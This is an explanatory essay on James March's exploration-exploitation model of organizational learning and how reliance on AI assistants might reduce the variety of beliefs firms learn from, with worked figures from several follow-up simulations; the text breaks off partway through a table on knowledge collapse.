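# Does learning from AI assistants erode the exploration that organizations depend on?

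## March's model of how an organization and its members learn from each other

Organizational learning is the branch of management research that studies how firms, hospitals, agencies and other organizations acquire knowledge that remains after the people who brought it in have left. Much of that knowledge is kept in manuals, rules, routines and databases. New staff learn from these, and occasionally someone who knows better gets them changed. James March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated this mutual learning on a computer and found that an organization whose members quickly adopt its beliefs tends to end up knowing less than one whose members adopt them slowly. AI assistants are systems, today usually built on large language models, that workers consult for answers, drafts or decisions. Their use raises the question of whether real workplaces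 are becoming more like the first kind of organization.

Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, describe a large medical-device company that required roughly 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. A service engineer there might have to repair a pump that keeps stopping. She could call a colleague who has repaired dozens of these pumps and has his own theory about why they stop, or she could ask the assistant, which would probably give every engineer much the same answer. Some workers do seem to be choosing AI, since Hale (2026), in *Report warns employees are increasingly asking AI questions*, reported that employees now ask it questions they used to ask their co-workers. The assistant's answer may well be better most of the time. But the colleague's theory might be right where the company's official account is wrong, and if nobody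 asks him about it, it may never be added to the manual.

*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on generative AI and human skill, raises the general concern that organizations that pool and reuse AI-assisted knowledge may gain efficiency but lose variety, meaning how much members' beliefs, methods or ideas differ. Heavy use of an assistant doesn't prove that this is happening. At the medical-device company, 31 percent of queries were repeated or off-task, apparently because people were filling a quota, and Gong and colleagues measured queries and sales but not what people came to believe. The relevant behavior for the comparison with the simulation is deference, which means adopting an AI system's answer in place of one's own judgment. Whether deference could affect a company the way fast learning affects a simulated organization depends on how the simulation works.

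### Exploration, exploitation and the organizational code

Exploration is trying new possibilities whose returns are uncertain and distant. March's examples are search, experimentation, play and discovery. Exploitation is refining and using what already works, and his examples include production, efficiency and execution. An organization needs both, and they compete for the same money and time. If it only explores, it pays for many experiments and never gets good at anything. It settles into a stable but second-rate routine if it only exploits.

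Without intervention, organizations drift toward exploitation because its results come sooner and are easier to trace. A sales team that refines its existing pitch sees the effect within weeks, but one that tries a new market may wait years, and any gain may appear in another department's figures. So people learn to favour exploitation. Practice then makes them better at the familiar activity, which improves its results and encourages more practice. An organization can become so competent at an inferior method that a superior one, which nobody there has practised, looks worse whenever someone tries it. March calls this kind of learning "potentially self-destructive" because it works in the short run but does damage later.

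His first model takes one piece of this problem, the exchange between an organization's members and its organizational code. The code is the set of beliefs, rules and practices that an organization treats as received truth and teaches its members. At the medical-device company it would include the service manual and the training course for new engineers. Members learn from the code, and the code in turn changes to match what some members believe. (Manuals do not learn anything, of course. People rewrite them, and "the code learns" is shorthand for that.)

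Exploration in March's model means that members keep disagreeing with the code long enough for a better belief held by some of them to enter it. Nobody runs experiments or has new ideas once the simulation has started.

### The rules

Reality consists of m dimensions, each with a correct answer that is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Each of n members holds a belief of 1, −1 or 0 on every dimension, where 0 means no opinion. The organization's code holds beliefs of the same kind. The code starts at 0 on every dimension, while the members' starting beliefs are random, with the three values equally likely. On average, a member therefore starts out right on a third of the dimensions, wrong on a third and with no opinion on a third. This amounts to no net knowledge, because the right and wrong answers cancel.

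Time runs in periods, and in every period members learn from the code while the code learns from members.

When the code is nonzero on a dimension and differs from a member's belief, the member adopts the code's value with probability p1, the socialization rate. This probability applies to each dimension separately. Where the code is still 0, the member's belief does not change.

The code's side takes a little more machinery. The simulation compares everybody's beliefs with reality and picks out the members who match it on more dimensions than the code does. March calls these members the superior group. On any dimension where the code already agrees with the majority of that group, it stays put. Where it disagrees with the majority, the probability that it nevertheless remains unchanged at the end of the period is

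(1 − p2)^k

The code learning rate is p2, and k is the number of people in the superior group who differ from the code on that dimension minus the number who do not. (*The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation* (Chanda, Ray and Mckelvey, 2018), which rebuilt the model, leaves members with no opinion out of this count.) The chance that the code changes in a period is 1 − (1 − p2)^k, so a wide majority changes it faster than a narrow one. With p2 at 0.1, the chance is 0.10 for a margin of one person, 0.27 for a margin of three, and 0.65 for a margin of ten.

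In the model, members never learn from each other directly. If an engineer has the right idea about pumps, it can reach the engineer at the next desk only through the manual.

The selection step allows fifty members who start with random guesses, and a code that starts blank, to learn. People who have more right than wrong overall are slightly more likely than not to be right on any one dimension where they have an opinion, and a majority of such people is even more likely to be right. The code adopts that majority's view, which soon makes it more accurate than the average member, and members who then copy it usually become more accurate too. Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, considers it one of the most important and least emphasized points in the original paper that people can learn as part of a suitably organized system when none of them could have learned alone.

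### One belief, followed through

In the pump example, suppose the manual gives a sensor as the cause, but one engineer correctly believes it is a worn seal. The code is then wrong on this dimension. As long as the manual does not change, she gives up her belief with probability p1 in each period, so the chance that she still holds it after t periods is (1 − p1)^t.

| Socialization rate (p1) | Chance the belief survives one period | Chance it survives five periods | Average time until she drops it |
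|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 10 periods |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 2 periods |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.00001 | 1.1 periods |

In the model, a slow learner is a member with a low socialization rate, who keeps a differing belief for longer. The term has nothing to do with ability. The engineer has a better than even chance of still believing in the seal after five periods if her rate is 0.1, but only a one in a hundred thousand chance if it is 0.9.

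Meanwhile, the manual has to change to match her belief before she adopts the one it contains. This can happen only if she belongs to the superior group, which depends on everything else she believes, and most of the group agrees with her. Suppose four people in the group blame the seal and one blames the sensor, so k is 3. With a code learning rate of 0.1, the probability that the manual changes within a single period is then 1 − 0.9^3, or about 0.27.

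Those odds are decent if the manual has several chances to be corrected, as it usually does when members learn slowly, but when they learn fast it mostly has only one. At p1 = 0.9, there is a 66 percent chance that all four supporters of the seal have switched to the sensor by the end of the first period, and everyone who has switched now counts on the sensor's side. The majority that could have corrected the manual is then gone, and its former members don't remember that they used to hold the correct belief.

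Jo (2024), in *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, calculated how likely the code is to end up right in the simplest case, where there is one question, the code is wrong about it and only one member is right. If p is that member's chance per period of adopting the code's belief and q is the code's chance per period of learning from that member, the probability is q/(p + q − pq). With q at 0.27, as in the earlier example, this is 0.79 when p is 0.1 and 0.29 when p is 0.9. The result does not depend on the organization's size. Jo also points out that when the code is already right, a high p does no long-run harm and only gets everyone to the truth sooner.

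### Fast learners, slow learners and who gains

For the published results March used 30 dimensions and 50 members, and averaged 80 runs for each setting. He reports that changing the number of dimensions or members did not alter the general pattern. (The program itself had some quirks. According to Chanda (2021), in *Mandating Code Disclosure is Unnecessary*, it contained three features that the article omitted or contradicted, and taking them out made the findings stronger.)

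When reality stays fixed and nobody joins or leaves, every run ends with all fifty members and the code agreeing on every dimension. This happens because each adjustment removes a difference between the code and a member, so members become more alike as they learn. Some of the beliefs they end up sharing are false, and these stay false because once everyone agrees, the code has nobody left to learn from. Long-run knowledge is the share of reality they have right at that point.

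The organization's final knowledge was highest, by a wide margin, when the code learned fast and the members learned slowly. As in the pump manual example, the code has to learn from members before they adopt its beliefs, here on thirty dimensions at once. A member who copies the code gains immediately, because the code is on average closer to reality than the member is. But everyone is worse off later, because the code can improve only by learning from people who deviate from it, and there is now one fewer of them. Fast learning also brings the organization to its resting point sooner, so for a while it can look like the better policy.

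A faster-learning code increased long-run knowledge when members learned slowly but reduced it when they learned fast. March doesn't explain this reversal separately, but the model's rules suggest an explanation. A fast code fills in nearly all its blanks in the first period or two from the majority's beliefs at that point, and fast-learning members then adopt its mistakes along with everything else. A slow code tends to fill in first the dimensions on which the superior group largely agrees. It leaves the more doubtful dimensions blank for longer, and members keep their own beliefs on a dimension while the code is blank there.

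Real organizations contain both people who conform readily and people who are stubborn, so March also modeled a mixed population, in which some members had a p1 of 0.9 and the rest had a p1 of 0.1. The mixed group reached higher long-run knowledge than a uniform group with the same average p1. The table above shows why. In a uniform group with a p1 of 0.5, a differing belief has a 3 percent chance of surviving five periods. If half the members have a p1 of 0.1 and half have 0.9, the average is the same, but a randomly chosen member's differing belief has a 30 percent chance of surviving that long, almost entirely because of the slow learners.

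In a mixed organization, a larger share of fast learners meant less knowledge in the end. Chanda and colleagues reran this part with 10,000 runs per setting instead of 80. The organization's code ended with over 80 percent of reality right when seven-eighths of the members were slow learners, and about 70 percent when seven-eighths were fast. When members started with worse beliefs, the mostly fast group did better.

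Under March's starting conditions and in a stable world, an organization full of fast learners still ends up at seventy percent, far more than its members knew when they arrived. It misses the last part of the possible improvement, but that is not the disaster people sometimes use the model to predict.

March looked at knowledge in period 20, before beliefs had fully settled, and found that slow learners produced a disproportionate share of the gains, while fast learners received a disproportionate share. Only the fast learners benefited from being mixed with the other group. This is because a slow learner keeps a correct but unpopular belief until the code picks it up. Fast learners then adopt it almost at once, while the other slow learners take a long time.

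No individual has an obvious reason to learn slowly. Whatever the others do, a member who wants to be right next week does best by copying the code, errors included, because the code is usually right. But March writes that "rapid socialization may hurt the socializers even as it helps the socialized." If people choose their own learning rates, an organization will probably end up with fewer slow learners than would be good for it. This can happen even if no one is lazy or conformist by temperament.

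### Newcomers

Hiring can preserve disagreement, as slow learning does. In the next version of the model, each member has probability p3 of leaving in each period, and a newcomer with random beliefs replaces each one who does. This turnover greatly lowers the average member's knowledge, because members know more the longer they stay and turnover shortens their stay.

How turnover affects the code depends on how quickly members conform. When they learn slowly, turnover only hurts, because people leave before they have absorbed what the organization knows, and there is already plenty of disagreement without it. When they learn fast, moderate turnover makes the code better by period 20 and also raises the knowledge of longer-serving members. In Rodan's extended version of the model, a little turnover removed the penalty for fast socialization altogether.

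Newcomers help even though, on average, they know less than the people they replace. What long-serving members know is already in the code, so another member like them would add almost nothing. A newcomer who is wrong about most things may still be right about something that everyone else has wrong. The benefit comes entirely from this difference. In March's model, recruits arrive with beliefs that are independent of the code, and an organization that hires candidates because they already think as it does would lose much of the effect.

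More than twenty years before he published the model, March had tried to hire people with different ideas himself. According to *The Lost Experiment in Exploration and Exploitation* (Kavanagh, 2011), he became the first dean of social science at the University of California's new Irvine campus in 1964, avoided the usual departments and helped to hire some 45 mostly young staff. Candidates were chosen for having interesting ideas, even if nobody there shared them. William Sharpe, a recruit who later won a Nobel prize, remembered it as "a really interesting experiment, but unfortunately all the rats died." This anecdote doesn't test the model, but it does suggest that variety in a real organization causes problems that are missing from a model whose fifty members are strings of numbers.

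### When the world changes

March then let reality, which had been fixed so far, change over time. In every period, each dimension of reality could flip, from 1 to −1 or back, with probability p4. He set p4 at 0.02 and both learning rates at 0.5. With thirty dimensions, a little more than one flips every two periods on average.

Without turnover, the code's knowledge climbed to a moderate level, then fell to 0 and fluctuated randomly around it. The fall makes sense on the scale used by Rodan, to whom March had given the original program. Rodan scored knowledge from −1 (everything wrong) to 1 (everything right), so a score of 0 means the code was no more accurate than guessing. If the score were the share of correct answers, guessing would give about 0.5, because each question has two possible answers.

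The collapse happens because the members and the code come to agree. Once they all hold the same beliefs, neither can change the other, and their beliefs stay fixed whatever happens outside. Each flip then usually makes a correct belief false, though occasionally it makes a false one correct. At this rate of change, fixed beliefs lose 4 percent of their expected score on Rodan's scale every period, so the expected score halves about every 17 periods. The decline starts before agreement is complete, as soon as the remaining disagreement corrects the code more slowly than the world changes.

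Turnover prevented this. When p3 was 0.1, about five of the fifty members left in each period, and the code kept a moderate level of knowledge for as long as the simulation ran. Fast conformity therefore leaves an organization with somewhat less knowledge than it could have had in a stable world, but it eventually leaves an organization without turnover with no knowledge at all in a changing world, which is a much more alarming result.

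In a changing world, members benefit from turnover in their organization, as long as they are not the ones who leave. March expected members to push for secure positions for themselves while restricting such positions for others.

All of these results depend on March's assumption that "neither the individuals nor the organizations experience reality." Members never discover a mistaken belief by observing the world. Reality affects learning only through the total scores that the simulation compares to decide who belongs to the superior group. As Kavanagh notes, these totals identify the people who know more overall but not which of their beliefs are true, so the code copies their errors too.

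In a workplace, the nearest equivalent to that comparison would be a track record, such as repairs that hold, sales that close or forecasts that come true. Track records are noisy, and promotion does not always follow them, so the model overstates how well organizations identify the members worth learning from. The argument about slow learners depends on the code learning selectively. When Chanda and colleagues had the code learn from all members equally, the members' learning speed did not affect what the organization came to know.

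On the other hand, the model is pessimistic in assuming that members can't check their beliefs against reality. Engineers open the pumps they repair, and one who finds a worn seal can correct a false belief in a way that none of March's fifty members can. A company full of such engineers could recover even after everyone had come to agree on a false belief, which the simulated organization can't do without newcomers. But the engineer would still have to hold on to her discovery until it was added to the manual. If she finds the worn seal but defers to the manual, which says the fault is in the sensor, the company learns nothing.

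## The case that AI assistants use up the variety organizations learn from

One position is that AI assistants will routinely deprive companies of corrections like the engineer's discovery of the worn seal. Each time someone defers to an assistant, the organization loses one of the disagreements that it would learn from in March's model. The assistant may well be right more often than the person who consults it, and people have more reason to defer as it improves.

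Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, divides the loss into two stages. AI systems reduce variety because statistical optimization pulls their output toward what is common, and users reduce it further by deferring. (Ghafouri also expects standardized output to carry ideas between fields more easily, which would be a benefit.)

March's simulation contains members and a code but no assistant, so anyone who applies it to AI has to decide which parts an assistant would change. There are at least three possibilities, and one product can fit several.

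### A faster way to the firm's own manual

Suppose the medical-device company connects its assistant to the service manual. The manual is still the code in March's model, but the engineer now sees its explanation of the fault at every repair without having to look it up. This makes her more likely to give up a belief that differs from the manual in any given period, so the socialization rate p1 rises.

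The value of p1 also rises for everybody, including people who hardly ever opened the manual. These are the slow learners who did so much to improve the code in March's model. If an assistant moved them from a p1 of 0.1 to 0.5, very few of their differing beliefs would survive even five periods. March simulated the consequences of a high p1, but the claim that an assistant produces one is an inference about how people behave when an official answer is always at hand.

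Simulations of older office software lend this case some support. Kane and Alavi (2005), in *Information Technology and Organizational Learning*, rebuilt March's model with 100 members who could also learn from one another, either face to face, by e-mail or through databases of best practice. Each of ten groups kept a database of its majority view. Members who relied on databases alone learned very fast, but their knowledge stopped rising within the first few rounds, and almost all differences between them had disappeared by about round 8. Those who relied on e-mail learned more slowly but had overtaken them by about round 15. Each e-mail passed on only a third of the sender's beliefs, so members stayed different for longer and could keep learning from each other.

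When members used all three channels equally, the databases had the most influence, and variety disappeared much as it did when members used only databases. But Kane and Alavi also found that organizations using a mix of channels ended up with at least as much knowledge as those using any single channel. So a database did little harm as one source among several, even though it made members more alike.

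*Extending March's Exploration and Exploitation* (Bray and Prietula, 2007) modeled something closer to a company-wide assistant. It gave a simulated firm of about 136 people a shared store of its experts' beliefs, described as a code that everyone can consult, and let reality change over time. In one version, the firm had four levels, managers learned readily from their staff, and nobody left. Average accuracy, on a scale where 1 means everything right, was 0.51 without the store, 0.50 when people used it frequently and 0.44 when they depended on it. With some turnover, the figures were 0.60, 0.75 and 0.69. Dependence was worse than frequent use in both versions, but it was worse than having no store only when nobody left.

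The store also made turnover, one of March's remedies, less effective. Across thousands of randomly chosen settings, an extra percentage point of turnover raised accuracy by about 0.021 in firms without a store and by only 0.003 in firms with one. Bray and Prietula attribute this difference to the store keeping departed members' beliefs in use, whether or not those beliefs were right.

Neither pair of researchers simulated an AI assistant, so extending their findings from a database to a system that quotes one requires a further inference. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) makes that inference explicitly. It proposes packaging a firm's procedures as "skills" that AI agents load when they do a task, and it concedes that such packages are inherently exploitation. Citing March, it warns that a firm with packages for nearly everything may become increasingly efficient at second-rate methods. One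 of its safeguards is that an agent with no package for a task falls back on general reasoning.

That safeguard differs from what happened in March's model, where members kept their own beliefs on any question the code left blank. An AI agent's underlying model instead fills the blank with an answer from outside the firm.

### An assistant that takes the manual's place

Outside companies build most general-purpose assistants and train them largely on text from elsewhere. If the engineers consult such an assistant and accept its answers without question, it has become the organizational code, whatever the manual contains. This code hardly learns from the engineers, because a repair in one hospital does not change the answer the next engineer gets unless somebody arranges for it to.

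Here p2, the code learning rate, changes. In the earlier example of the seal, lowering p2 from 0.1 to 0.01 would cut the manual's chance of changing in each period from 27 percent to 3 percent. If p2 is 0, the code never changes, however large the majority against it.

A fall in p2 probably would not make up for a rise in p1, even though March found that a slower code did better when members learned fast. That benefit seems to come from the questions a slow code leaves blank, and an assistant answers nearly every question from its first day. It can therefore displace staff beliefs immediately while remaining as hard to correct as a slow code.

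If p2 were exactly 0, everyone would end up knowing what the assistant gets right and nothing more. Many companies would accept that, since an assistant that is right on 90 percent of the questions would leave the whole staff at 90 percent, which is more than March's organizations typically reached. The argument that assistants use up variety therefore has to rest on the other 10 percent. Those errors would be permanent, and they would probably concern whatever is peculiar to the firm, such as its unusual pumps or its oldest customers, which text from elsewhere covers least. The number of errors would also grow as the world changed, until the vendor trained a new version.

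All of this is inferred from March's rules. *The Impact of Human-Artificial Intelligence Partnerships on Organizational Learning* (Hendriks, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) comes nearest to testing it, with simulations in which an organization's human members had artificial assistants that could both teach them and learn from them. The simulated organization performed best when people and assistants influenced each other's learning equally. This fits the worry about one-way influence, but it also suggests that the fault lies in how a company sets up its assistant, since the company can choose to feed corrections back to it.

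### Fewer routines and less knowledge of why they work

A company can also narrow its own learning by using a model trained entirely on its own records. In *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022) argue this about routines, the regular ways an organization gets a task done. In their account, people learn by acting on their surroundings, seeing what happens and reasoning about it. Because each person's experience differs, an organization accumulates several ways of doing the same thing. Machine learning is much faster, but it finds patterns in data that already exist.

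Replacing people's decisions with a model's therefore risks leaving an organization with fewer different routines and less knowledge of why the remaining ones work, when they apply and what they have in common with other tasks. Balasubramanian and colleagues expect both losses to worsen the myopia of learning, a tendency to focus on the here and now, though they say circumstances can strengthen or weaken the effect.

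In *AI and Machine Learning*, Balasubramanian gives the example of a firm that receives 100 job applications and wants the five best. A person needs hours or days to choose them. A model trained on past decisions needs seconds, but it may pass over an excellent candidate who does not resemble the people the firm chose before. Suppose ten recruiters used to do this work, each with a private theory of what makes a good engineer. Their theories led to different hires, and after a few years an attentive company could see whose hires had done well. If one model replaces the recruiters, the company has only one theory, and because it never sees how the candidates it rejects would have performed, its records contain little that could show the theory to be wrong.

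The second loss has no counterpart in March's simulation, where a belief is only a 1 or a −1 and nobody has reasons for holding it. In practice, an engineer who follows a recommended repair without knowing why the seal wears out can't tell when that repair will fail.

Balasubramanian and colleagues offer a theory without data or a simulation, and they wrote it before the recent generative tools appeared. Balasubramanian accepts that these tools might absorb more human experience than the models the paper describes, but still thinks that in many contexts people are better at noticing mistakes and considering a wider range of options.

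### The same assistant in every firm

Even if every employee of a firm thought alike, people at other firms might think differently, and the firm could learn from them by hiring them or copying their products. An assistant shared across firms would reduce this variety too. *Now Entering* (Horwath, 2026) describes a copywriter at a software company who spends his mornings checking drafts by AI agents because his executives would prefer him not to write at all. Competitors' employees check drafts by similar agents, built on the same few language models. Horwath compares this to an industry where every company has hired the same person.

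In March's model, a shared assistant would do harm by making turnover less useful. Turnover helped only because newcomers' beliefs were independent of the organizational code. A recruit who has spent five years at a competitor consulting the same assistant brings in much less that is new. The claim that a shared assistant would make most recruits like this is an inference.

Relying on the same assistant can also harm firms more directly, by causing them to make the same mistakes. If three firms each have an independent one in ten chance of misjudging a new material, all three will misjudge it one time in a thousand. If they all rely on one assistant with the same error rate, they will all misjudge it one time in ten, and no competitor will have the right answer to show them their mistake. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) reports that Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that sharing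 an algorithm can make everyone worse off, even when it is better than anything the firms had on their own.

Buying from a second vendor restores some variety, but less of it among the options that hardly anybody has considered, which exploration depends on. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared the brands that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models recommend to customers. The two companies' models tended to recommend different brands but to leave out the same ones, mostly small and little-known brands.

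Competition may lead firms to make different choices. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that drug companies with the same prediction algorithm would not all pursue the compound it ranks first, because only one of them can patent it. That seems right as long as people decide what to do with the ranking, but it's less clear what happens when they delegate that decision too. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* also reports experiments by Ballestero and colleagues in which human players learned to differ from one another when the game rewarded it, while language models kept making similar choices.

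### Why people would choose it anyway

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which people keep relying heavily on AI even though it holds their group back, because the heaviest users do best individually. It extends the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's model of how human skills build up over generations. Skill in the model has no upper limit, whereas March's organizations had thirty questions to get right.

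In every generation, which here means one round of learning, each person looks for the most skilled individual within reach and tries to copy that person's skill, z. Most copies fall short and a few turn out better than the original. The learner's new skill is a random draw:

z′ ~ Gumbel(z − α, β)

Zhong and colleagues assume that a learner tries several times and keeps the best try, so they use the Gumbel distribution, which describes the best result out of many attempts and has a long upper tail. The error α is how far the most common result falls below the level of the person copied. The spread β sets how much results vary. Creative writing has a high α because it is hard to copy, and a high β because people's attempts differ widely. Both are low for business writing.

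In the model, AI lowers both the error and the spread. People who use it as a complement ask for suggestions but do most of the work themselves, which in the main comparison cuts the error by 20% and the spread by 5%. People who use it as a substitute let it produce most of the output, which cuts both by 50%. The table shows the results of the model's formulas at its baseline values (α = 1, β = 0.5 and a population of 1,000) when everyone copies the same person.

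| Use of AI | Error (α) | Spread (β) | Average learner compared with the person copied | Best of 1,000 learners compared with the person copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.71 | +2.74 |
| Complement | 0.8 | 0.475 | −0.53 | +2.76 |
| Substitute | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.36 | +1.37 |

Individuals have reason to look at the fourth column. The average substitute user comes closest to the person copied and is therefore more skilled than the average user of either other strategy. But the group's progress depends on the last column, because the best learner of this round is the person whom everyone copies in the next. The expected gain of the best learner is

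−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners. Substitute use halves α and β, so it also halves the gain. As many people as before surpass the person they copied, about one in eight, but they do so by half as much.

Zhong and colleagues started one simulated population with 10 percent substitute users and another with 10 percent complement users, and ran each a hundred times. The substitute population led at first, but the complement population overtook it after 18 generations. That delay is a poor guide to how long a real organization would take. Based on the figures in the table, a population of only substitute users would fall behind as early as the second generation, so the delay probably reflects the time substitute use takes to spread from the first 10 percent.

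Substitute use spreads because people imitate success. In the model, each person meets another at random, and the greater the other person's advantage in skill, the more likely they are to adopt that person's way of using AI. At the baseline setting, an average complement user who meets an average substitute user switches about 85 percent of the time. When everyone can meet everyone, substitute use always takes over eventually. Both kinds of AI users displace people who don't use AI, and then substitute users displace complement users.

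Substitute users reduce variety but lose nothing personally by doing so. Everyone copies the best person available, however that person got there, so substitute users benefit as much as anyone else from a breakthrough by someone who worked alone. March's fast learners benefited from the slow learners in the same way. As more people become substitute users, there are fewer such breakthroughs to copy, but no individual can change this by switching back, and anyone who does will on average be less skilled.

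Strong boundaries between groups can reverse the outcome. Zhong and colleagues divided 1,000 people into three groups, one without AI, one with some complement users and one with some substitute users. People copied skills only within their own group. They could adopt ways of using AI from anyone but met members of their own group more often. If the boundary holds long enough, the complement group's ordinary members become more skilled because their group is better at producing breakthroughs, and people in the other groups who meet them start to copy how they use AI. With a weak boundary, substitute use spreads into the complement group before this can happen.

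Complement use won reliably only when more than about 90 percent of these meetings took place within the group. (These runs assumed that complement users give up 40 or 50 percent of their spread instead of 5, so the threshold may not hold for the values in the table.) A company would find this condition hard to meet, because its employees have friends in the same trade, change jobs and see the same advice online. If its competitors use the same assistant, the companies are not even separated by using different products. A company that relied on its culture to keep people thinking for themselves would need that culture to be unusually closed.

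Substitution slows progress more in larger populations, because the formula multiplies β by the logarithm of the population size, N. The simulations match the formula on this point, although a sentence in the paper's supplement contradicts it. The formula also implies that above roughly 1,700 people, even complement use slows progress a little. In the population of 1,000 it does not slow it, so this is mainly an argument against handing work over to AI rather than against using it.

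At these values, skill still grows under substitution at half the speed, although the paper uses the term "cultural collapse." Zhong and colleagues chose reductions they considered plausible rather than estimating them from data, and they acknowledge that Henrich's model lacks strong empirical validation. They also mention that AI might let people complete rounds of learning faster. With the values in the table, a population of substitute users that completed each round in half the time would progress exactly as fast as one without AI.

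An early gain from AI followed by a decline does not by itself show that a company has lost variety. Edward Anderson, Patrick Figge and Kyle Lewis simulated software teams over five years, in work that the McCombs School of Business describes in *AI*. Productivity rose to 12.5 times its starting level, began to fall after six months and three years later was only three times the starting level. The cause was nearly the reverse of March's. AI helped each person specialize until colleagues no longer understood one another's work, so the team had too little in common.

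### When only the best firm wins

The argument so far is that losing variety makes learning slower or incomplete. March's 1991 article also contains a separate model in which variety matters even if nobody learns from it. The model covers what he calls competition for primacy, where the reward depends on finishing first. Examples might be a patent race or a contract that goes to a single bidder.

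A firm's performance on any occasion is a random draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with some mean and standard deviation. The firm faces N rivals whose performances have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A firm with the same mean and standard deviation as its rivals would finish first with probability 1/(N + 1), so a change is an advantage if it raises the firm's chance of finishing first above that.

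Suppose an assistant makes a firm's performance better on average but more predictable, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.7. This helps the firm against a single rival whose performance has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The difference between their performances has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of √(0.7² + 1²), or 1.22, so the firm wins about 60 percent of the time.

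Against 100 rivals, the firm with the assistant has to beat the best of them, whose performance is typically about 2.46. An ordinary firm has a 0.7 percent chance of reaching that level. The firm with the assistant has a mean 0.3 higher, but 2.46 is still more than three of its own standard deviations above that mean, so its chance is about 0.1 percent. The best rival's performance varies around 2.46, and the next table takes this into account.

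| Number of rivals | Ordinary firm's chance of finishing first | Chance with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 8.5% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.3% |

With ten rivals, the assistant is already a slight handicap. As the number of rivals grows without limit, the outcome depends only on the spread and no longer on the mean.

March applied this to computers in 1991. He expected information technology to raise average performance substantially and improve a firm's position where speed is decisive, as in watching for sudden threats or opportunities. But he thought that in many situations extra data and more detailed analysis would improve the reliability of decisions more than their average quality. A firm would then be less likely to finish last and possibly less likely to finish first. He was writing about the decision aids of his day, and whether today's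 AI assistants have the same effect depends on how much they raise average performance. If the mean rose from 0.3 to 1 and the standard deviation stayed at 0.7, the firm would have a better chance of finishing first than any of its 100 rivals.

For a hospital or an airline, where avoiding the worst result matters more than achieving the best, less variation in performance would be welcome. And if every firm in an industry adopted the same assistant, none would fall behind the others, since all would be more predictable. But customers would lose out because the best firm would be worse. The best of 100 ordinary firms typically performs at 2.46, while the best of 100 firms with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.7 typically performs at only 2.02, even though the average firm has improved. These figures assume that the firms' results are independent, but a shared assistant would make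 them less so.

But March also argued that firms that can't win on average performance have a reason to gamble, and that if they do, stronger competitors may have to gamble too. A company in a crowded market might therefore keep some employees from using the assistant, or pursue projects the assistant rates poorly. It would have to do this deliberately, because employees paid for their average results would still do better to defer to the assistant.

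## The case that AI weakens the incentive to learn at first hand

In March's model and most of the arguments built on it, somebody in the organization already holds the right belief, and the danger is that it disappears before anyone else adopts it. Another position is that the damage happens earlier, because relying on an assistant can keep people from forming a dissenting belief at all. Suppose an assistant reads a pump's error log and correctly names the faulty part. The engineer can swap the part and drive to her next job without working out why it failed.

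Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this worry mathematically for a whole economy in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In the model's worst outcome, which they call knowledge collapse, people get excellent advice about their own situation but no longer have enough general knowledge to use it.

### One effort, two kinds of knowledge

In the model, a good decision takes both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own case. The engineer needs to know how such pumps fail and what is wrong with the one in front of her. The model treats each kind of knowledge as an estimate of a number, which counts as right if it falls within one unit of the true value. Being right about the case has no value without the general knowledge.

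People have to put in effort to improve their estimates. An engineer who investigates a faulty pump gets good evidence about that pump and, as a by-product, weak evidence about pumps in general. The community pools this weak evidence and passes it on to the next generation. Each person's contribution is negligible, so nobody considers it when deciding how hard to work. People investigate only to resolve their own case, and AI can help them do that.

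The model measures knowledge as precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. Leaving out a constant, a person's precision about her own case is

Y = c + e + A

where c is what she would know anyway, e is her effort and A is the accuracy of the AI's advice. Extra precision helps less the more of it she already has, so accurate advice makes her own effort less worthwhile.

General knowledge is a stock, X, which changes from one period to the next:

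1/X(next) = 1/(X + E) + d

E is what everyone's pooled effort adds to the stock, and d is how much the world changes in the meantime. If d were 0, the stock would never shrink, however little effort people made. Because the world changes, each generation has to replace what has gone out of date.

A person's expected payoff is

v·G(X) + w·G(X)·G(Y) − cost of effort

G(X) is the chance of being right about the general question, and G(Y) is the chance of being right about the case. Being right about the general question alone is worth v, and being right about both adds w. Her effort raises only G(Y), but the gain is multiplied by G(X), so someone who understands little about pumps gains little from looking closely at one. This could create a spiral in which AI advice reduces effort, less effort shrinks the stock of general knowledge, and the smaller stock further reduces the reward for effort.

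### When the stock runs down to nothing

Whether the spiral ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which people change their effort when its reward changes by 1 percent. Suppose the stock of general knowledge is already very small and then halves. The reward for effort falls by about 29 percent, and the effort needed to keep the stock from shrinking further falls to a quarter of what it was. With an elasticity of 2, people halve their effort, which is still more than needed, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they cut their effort to an eighth, which is too little, so the stock keeps falling.

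The threshold is an elasticity of 4, which would be a strong reaction, with people cutting their effort by about a third when the reward for it fell by a tenth.

Above that line, the outcome depends on how much general knowledge a community starts with. With only moderately accurate AI, a community's knowledge settles at a high level if it starts above a certain threshold and drifts to zero if it starts below. More accurate AI raises the threshold and lowers the high level until the two meet. Past that point, every community's knowledge drifts to zero, so a small improvement in AI could start a very large loss of knowledge.

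Below an elasticity of 4, the trap does not arise, but the stock still shrinks as AI improves. The table applies the model's equations to an example with an elasticity of 1, in which a decision succeeds only if both estimates are right. In this example, the cost of effort is e²/2, c is 1, d is 0.1, and E is ten times each person's effort. The figures apply once the stock has settled.

| Accuracy of AI advice (A) | Effort compared with no AI | Right about the general question | Right about own case | Right about both |
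|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 94% | 72% | 68% |
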